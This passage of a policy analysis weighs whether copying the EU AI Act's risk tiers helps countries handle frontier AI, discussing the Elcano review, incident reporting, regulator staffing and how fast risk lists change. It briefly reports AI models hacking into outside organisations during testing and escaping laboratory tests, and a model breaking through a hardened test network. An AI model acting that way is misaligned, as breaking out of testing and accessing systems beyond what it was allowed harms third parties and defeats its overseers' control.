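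Tests can also harm organisations outside the company. In July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Act's exclusion for research doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which doesn't fit an accidental escape from a laboratory test well. California's SB 53 is clearer here because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

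The tiers alone cover one of the five systems well and the chatbot partly. The rest of the Act adds the most coverage for the hacking model and the least for the model kept for internal use, which may be the most capable of the five.

### Elcano's nine malicious uses

*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, identifies nine ways people could deliberately use AI to cause harm and rates how well the Act covers each. The right-hand column shows what the tiers contribute, as the law stands in December 2026.

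| Malicious use | Elcano's rating of the whole Act | What the tiers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No direct coverage | Nothing |
| Autonomous AI that someone builds to be destructive | No direct coverage | Human oversight, for high-risk systems only |
| Autonomous weapons | No direct coverage | Nothing, since the Act excludes military AI |
| Concentration of power | No direct coverage | Limits on predictive policing |
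| Disinformation and persuasion | Partial | A ban on harmful manipulation; labels for deepfakes and chatbots |
| Fake and abusive content | Partial | Labels, and now bans on certain sexual images |
| Fraud and scams | Partial | Labels, and perhaps the ban on harmful deception |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | Security for high-risk systems, not protection from AI attackers |
| State surveillance and oppression | Extensive | Bans on social scoring and several biometric uses |

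Elcano wrote before the Omnibus became law, so its complaint that the Act ignored non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material is out of date. It also criticised the Commission's proposal to exempt providers of some narrow systems from registering them. Legislators kept the duty to register in the final text.

The Elcano review seems too harsh on the rules for general-purpose models. It treats them as covering biological weapons and rogue AI only incidentally, although the Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks specifically. But for a country that copied only the tiers, the review's low ratings are about right, or even too high.

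Elcano says the gaps are partly deliberate. EU legislators left out harms that other laws already covered, such as the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Cyber Resilience Act for the security of digital products. This makes sense in Europe, but few governments will copy all of these laws. A government that copies only the tiers gets a law designed to work alongside others. Almada and Radu raised a similar worry about fundamental rights.

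Elcano goes further and predicts that the Act will have no global influence unless it covers the gravest risks. Adoption so far doesn't support this prediction. South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan all passed laws with tiers of some kind, and nothing suggests that they first checked whether the EU's list covered risks such as bioweapons. Governments may copy a law because it is available and respectable, in which case gaps in its coverage would harm safety more than they would limit its adoption.

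### What a copied law could build

Supporters of spreading the tiers can accept all this and still argue that a country is better prepared for frontier systems with a tiered law than with no AI law. Such a law creates an authority that can demand documents, and it requires companies to list their AI systems and report serious incidents. It also gives officials in different countries a shared vocabulary and legislators something to amend when a new danger appears.

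The inventory is the most practical of these benefits. In the EU, the technical file for a high-risk system must describe any pre-trained components the provider used. If researchers discovered a serious fault in a popular language model, an authority with these files could find out which banks, hospitals and employers depended on it. Without them, it would have to write to every company, and some might not reply.

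Incident reports are less promising for frontier safety. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's escape from a test would not qualify if it did no damage, although safety researchers would badly want to know about it. The reporting duties for high-risk systems haven't begun in the EU, so nobody knows yet what officials would learn from them.

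There is also little evidence, even in Europe, that a tiered law builds a capable regulator. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that most member states were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, although some may have had an authority without a listed contact.

The best evidence on countries that copy EU law comes from data protection. Bhatti, who opposes such copying, reports that Kenya's regulator put the gap between its needs and its resources at 76%. Egypt passed a data protection law in 2020 and still had no working regulator in 2022. The problems here are money and political will more than the EU's categories, and a home-grown law could have run into them too. Comparable staff and budget figures for the bodies that will enforce the AI laws of South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan would be much better evidence, but nobody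 seems to have published them.

The shared vocabulary is less consistent in practice than on paper. According to the DLA Piper lawyers, a study of EU AI start-ups found that 40% weren't sure whether their systems were high-risk and nearly a third thought they were, well above the Commission's estimate of 5–15% for all AI systems. Start-ups may build riskier products than average, so part of the difference could be real. But if so many European companies can't classify their own products, officials in Hanoi and Brussels may easily mean different things by "high-risk", and their lists already differ.

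Risk tiers have a short and mixed record as a base for frontier rules. EU legislators added the rules for general-purpose models while they were negotiating the AI Act. South Korea put a compute threshold and its high-impact category in the same Act. Brazil's senators kept the high-risk list but removed the duty on developers of generative AI to reduce risks before release. California and New York wrote frontier laws without tiers to build on. A tiered law can evidently include frontier rules, but legislators don't need one to write such rules, and having one doesn't ensure that they adopt them in full.

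### Where the staff would spend their time

Critics fear that officials will be too busy checking paperwork for CV-ranking systems to notice what frontier models can do. A study by engineers, most of them at Siemens, allows a partial test. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 obligations. Four raters then sorted these by whether they directly addressed a risk specific to AI, required an organisational process, or required a document.

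| Kind of obligation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or poisoned training data | 27 | 31% |
| Requires a process, such as risk management or keeping logs | 40 | 46% |
| Requires a document, such as instructions for use | 20 | 23% |

More than two-thirds of the obligations are therefore about procedure or paper. But the "process" group includes all 18 obligations on risk management, which are useful because they require a provider to look for dangers that the law doesn't name. The study counts obligations, not hours of work, and one data requirement may take longer to meet than ten about the contents of a manual. The raters all came from the same institution and agreed least about which obligations were specific to AI. Schnitzer and colleagues also find that the obligations don't explicitly address emergent behaviour, meaning abilities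 or conduct that nobody planned. That omission matters a great deal for a frontier model, though little for a CV ranker.

Again, the closest thing to evidence that paperwork crowds out enforcement comes from data protection. Cape Verde's regulator issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international data transfers in 2022, about five for every working day, and no fines. Bhatti sees this as typical of African regulators with small budgets. A lack of fines can also mean that companies complied or that officials preferred to warn them, so the figures are weak evidence that paperwork displaced enforcement.

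Europe has tried to avoid the problem by leaving most high-risk systems to national authorities and general-purpose models to the AI Office. The Office has still been short of staff. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of them working on implementing the Act, and called for more than 200. In July 2026 the Office gained 38 people to monitor AI companies, by McNeil's count. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030. If the EU struggles to find enough specialists, a country with a smaller budget is unlikely to hire enough for both jobs.

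Britain chose not to have risk tiers, but it has an institute that could spend five months building a single test and find out within days that the newest models beat it. This counts against the claim that a country needs the tiers to develop expertise in frontier systems. It doesn't prove that tiers would have got in the way, since Britain is rich and set up the institute for other reasons. The skills needed to enforce the tiers also hardly overlap with those needed to test frontier models. For example, knowing how to judge whether a recruiter properly oversees a ranking tool doesn't help an official work out whether a model can break into a network.

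People may also read "minimal risk" as "safe". The label covers whatever the lists leave out, so it can apply to a product that nobody has tested for anything. A hospital manager who sees it on a general assistant might reasonably assume that the product has been tested. This danger is plausible, but there seems to be no study of how buyers or officials understand the label, and the survey of start-ups suggests that companies make the opposite mistake and place themselves in too high a tier.

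### How quickly the lists can change

The Omnibus is some evidence against the view that early lists are hard to change, because it added two bans and went from proposal to publication in about eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

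Eight months is fast for the EU, which needed more than three years for the original Act. Legislators had an unusual reason to hurry, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August. They mainly postponed duties and left the eight areas of Annex III unchanged.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to get through its small, weakly defended network. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had got through the hardened one. If a legislator had proposed a new risk category as soon as the April result came out, it would at best have taken effect around the time it needed revising.

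Elcano suggests that the Commission protect people from persuasive AI by using its quicker power to add uses to Annex III, but that power covers only the annex's eight existing areas. A companion chatbot that persuades a lonely user to hand over his savings falls under none of them, so the Commission couldn't add it.

Some laws that copy the EU's tiers are easier to update than the EU's own. Vietnam's Prime Minister issues the country's list of high-risk systems, and South Korea's president can add areas by decree, so both could respond to a new danger within weeks. In Colorado, by contrast, legislators left an unpopular law unchanged for a year and then dropped the high-risk tier altogether. How hard a list is to change seems to depend on who controls it, and governments that copy the tiers can choose who that is.

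Even a flexible list is limited if it classifies AI by intended use. Vietnamese officials could add "software for attacking networks" to theirs, but developers of general models would truthfully say that their products are not intended for that.

### Harms that have already arrived

So far the tiers have been judged only by their effect on frontier safety. Many of their supporters would reject that starting point. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects for a job, or a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty score, suffers now and usually has less power than the company or ministry responsible. On this view, a law against such harms is justified even if it does nothing about AI with superhuman hacking abilities, and calling the tiers a distraction assumes that the people already being harmed can wait.

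The high-risk duties suit this purpose. Schnitzer and colleagues identified 19 obligations on data, 11 of which address risks specific to AI, including biased and unrepresentative training data. A vendor can hardly find out whether its CV ranker marks down disabled applicants without knowing which applicants are disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Omnibus amends the Act to let vendors use it to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

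Peru's authorities can order a bank in Lima to explain why it refused a loan, but they have no realistic way to stop a training run in California or inspect a model that exists only on its developer's computers. The government of a smaller country like Peru may therefore do more good per official by protecting borrowers and job applicants, even if it thinks frontier models are the greater danger.

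The reply has limits too. A cyberattack on a hospital in Lima would also hurt people with little power, possibly many at once. Some possible harms from frontier systems are irreversible, while a wrongly rejected applicant can at least apply elsewhere or appeal. Better data would narrow the disagreement over how to weigh likely, smaller harms against uncertain, larger ones, but wouldn't settle it, because the question is partly moral.

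Better data would still help this debate, because nobody has yet measured how many wrongful rejections the high-risk duties prevent, or whether any official who enforces them would otherwise have worked on frontier systems. The EU's duties have never applied, and South Korea's have applied for less than a year, without fines.

A country with few specialists could enforce the tiers at home and rely on others to test frontier models. The British institute publishes its main results, and a regulator in Lima can read them for free. This division of labour is reasonable for models that developers are willing to have tested, but it wouldn't help with a model that its developer shows to no one.
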